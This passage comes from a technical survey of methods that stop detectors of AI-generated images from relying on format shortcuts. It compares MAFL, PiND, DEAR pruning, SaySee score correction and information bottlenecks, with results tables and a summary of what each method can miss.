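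After training on two GANs, MAFL averaged 90.0% accuracy and 96.2% AP over the 15 test generators, 7.8 and 5.9 points more than VIB-Net. After training on two diffusion models, it averaged 90.8% and 96.3%, 3.1 and 1.5 points more than VIB-Net. These results come from MAFL's developers, but most of them also developed VIB-Net, so they are unlikely to have handicapped it.

MAFL tries to lower I(Z;G), the information that the features contain about which generator made a fake, whereas VIB-Net penalises I(Z;X), the information they contain about the whole image. MAFL is therefore less likely to discard a useful cue that all the generators share, but it also leaves in shortcuts that all the fakes share. If every fake is a PNG, for example, the file format doesn't help to tell the generators apart, so the adversarial loss doesn't penalise the detector for using it.

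### Learning helpful noise

The method most similar to the bottleneck is PiND, also called PiN-CLIP. Li and colleagues, who also retested VIB-Net, developed it after finding that a little random noise in the features improved transfer. Random noise was unreliable, and in one run the loss suddenly rose after about 150 steps, so PiND learns what noise to add. A small network takes the features of a training image and a text embedding of its label, and outputs a mean and a spread for Gaussian noise. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus a weighted cross-entropy computed with the noise added.

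Like a variational bottleneck, PiND draws Gaussian noise with the reparameterisation trick and trains on a variational bound. But PiND has no KL term to limit the information that gets through. Instead, it maximises the mutual information I(T;E) between the detection task T and the noise E, so that the noise makes the task easier. Because the noise depends on the label, the noise could do this just by revealing the label. The ordinary cross-entropy still makes the detector learn from the images.

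Li and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points in average accuracy over existing detectors. They suggest that small disturbances affect brittle shortcuts more than stable generative cues. This may be true of some shortcuts, but a format trace that separates the classes by a wide margin could survive the noise better than a faint generative cue. In their comparison with VIB-Net and Effort, the fakes matched the photographs in subject and size, so the results do not show whether PiND removes shortcuts based on those differences.

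### Pruning features with inpainted images

*Dissect and Prune* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common failure in which a detector labels almost all processed images authentic. NPR, for example, caught 95.9% of unprocessed fakes but only 12.2% after compression, resizing and colour changes. Its method, DEAR, repairs an existing detector by removing some of its feature channels.

To choose the channels, they have Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraw a random rectangle in each of about 6,400 photographs and blur the edges of the mask. For each of the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer, they calculate

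S = mean activation inside the rectangle − mean activation outside it.

A high S means the channel responds mainly to generated pixels, and a very negative S means it responds mainly to the photograph.

Both detectors in the DEAR study had learned a format shortcut. The real training photographs, from LSUN, had been compressed with WebP before being converted to PNG, and the fakes had not. Channels with very high or very low values of S tended to change more under WebP compression than those in the middle. DEAR therefore removes the channels at both extremes, keeps the rest of the network unchanged and trains a new linear classifier on the original data plus the inpainted images.

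The next table shows results on processed images. The Corvi detector was trained on latent diffusion images generated from captions, and the Rajan detector was trained on autoencoder reconstructions.

| Detector | AUC | Photographs recognised | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 0.792 | 97.3% | 47.7% |
| Corvi with DEAR | 0.923 | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| Rajan | 0.929 | 99.9% | 58.2% |
| Rajan with DEAR | 0.971 | 95.1% | 89.5% |

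The higher AUCs mean that DEAR did more than shift the threshold. But the repaired Corvi detector still flags almost a quarter of processed photographs as fake. The repaired Rajan detector flags only 5%, perhaps because aligned training had left it with fewer shortcuts.

In the retest by Xu and colleagues, the repaired Corvi detector had an average AUC of 0.88 on the latest generators, compared with 0.67 for B-Free. But on CO-SPY-Wild, a set of images from the web, the Corvi detector's AUC was 0.21, so it usually gave photographs higher scores than fakes.

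DEAR's selection can also miss shortcuts that mark the whole picture evenly, such as the effect of resizing. A channel that responds to such a mark should have about the same activation inside and outside the rectangle, so S is near zero and DEAR keeps the channel.

### Subtracting the effect of format

Xu and colleagues correct the final score rather than the features. Their detector, SaySee, never trains on fakes. It scores an image by how far the image's features lie along the direction from descriptions of real images to matching descriptions of generated ones.

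To measure how format affects this score, they save the same photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression. The offset for each combination is the average change in score relative to a large, losslessly saved version. For a new image, a statistical model uses the features to estimate how likely each combination is, and SaySee subtracts the expected offset. For example, if one kind of compression raises scores by 0.5, and the image has an 80% chance of having been compressed that way and a 20% chance of being uncompressed, SaySee subtracts 0.4. It corrects for image type and subject in a similar way.

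With the better of two encoders, the corrections reduced the average effect of swapping formats from 0.044 to 0.025 in AUC. They also raised the AUC in the worst combination of formats from 0.900 to 0.946, while the average over 24 ordinary test sets hardly changed. But when Xu and colleagues applied the corrections to a simpler version based on one pair of phrases, all three measures became slightly worse with this encoder. The method is also limited because photographs can only be used to measure how a format shifts the scores of real images, and WebP, for example, shifts the scores of fakes less.

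The earlier two-cue classifier is a case where subtraction could correct a trained detector. Its score, in log-odds, is ±3.89 for the format trace plus ±2.20 for the generative cue. Saving each photograph with and without the trace would show that the trace shifts the score by 7.78. Subtracting the trace's contribution would leave only the generative cue and raise accuracy in use from 50% to 90%.

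### Known and unknown shortcuts

The methods differ in what a developer must know or provide, and each can miss a different kind of shortcut.

| Method | What it changes | What the developer must provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | Training images | Properties to match and a model to regenerate photographs | Marks of the regeneration process |
| ACEF | Training images and features | Two ways of making matched fakes | Marks common to both |
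| GAPL | Training images and features | Fakes from many generators | Accidents common to those fakes |
| MAFL | Features | The generator of each training fake | Anything common to all the fakes |
| PiND | Features | Only real and fake labels | Shortcuts that withstand noise |
| DEAR | Feature channels | Images with known generated regions | Marks spread evenly over an image |
| SaySee | Final score | Photographs in known formats and categories | Unlisted conditions and effects specific to fakes |
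| Plain bottleneck | Latent code | Only real and fake labels | Shortcuts that predict the label better than generative cues |

Like PiND, a plain bottleneck doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut. This helps because matching the known differences seldom removes every difference. DDA copies the JPEG quality of every original, yet swapping formats changed its AUC by 0.069 on average. A bottleneck can drop features that nobody has listed, as long as they are unrelated to the label. It can also drop an unknown shortcut that is weaker than the generative cue, as in the earlier example with a trace that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time.

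The drawback of compression is that it preserves the most predictive features, which may include an unknown shortcut. The bottleneck's loss requires no information about shortcuts, but choosing β well does. A detector that relies on a strong shortcut performs very well on held-out images from the training source, so those results give a developer no reason to choose a β that weakens the shortcut. The developer needs test images in which the shortcut fails. Images from an independent source might work even if nobody knows what the shortcut is, but they could contain the same shortcut.

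Matched training data and a bottleneck should work well together. Matching makes the known shortcuts less predictive, and the bottleneck can then remove the weak shortcuts that nobody noticed. But the fakes should come from more than one process. If they all come from one autoencoder, a strong penalty could reduce the code to that autoencoder's most distinctive trace and make artefact bias worse.

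Combining strong compression with a correction after training is riskier. If compression has left only the format trace in the code, subtracting the effect of format reduces the detector's accuracy to chance.
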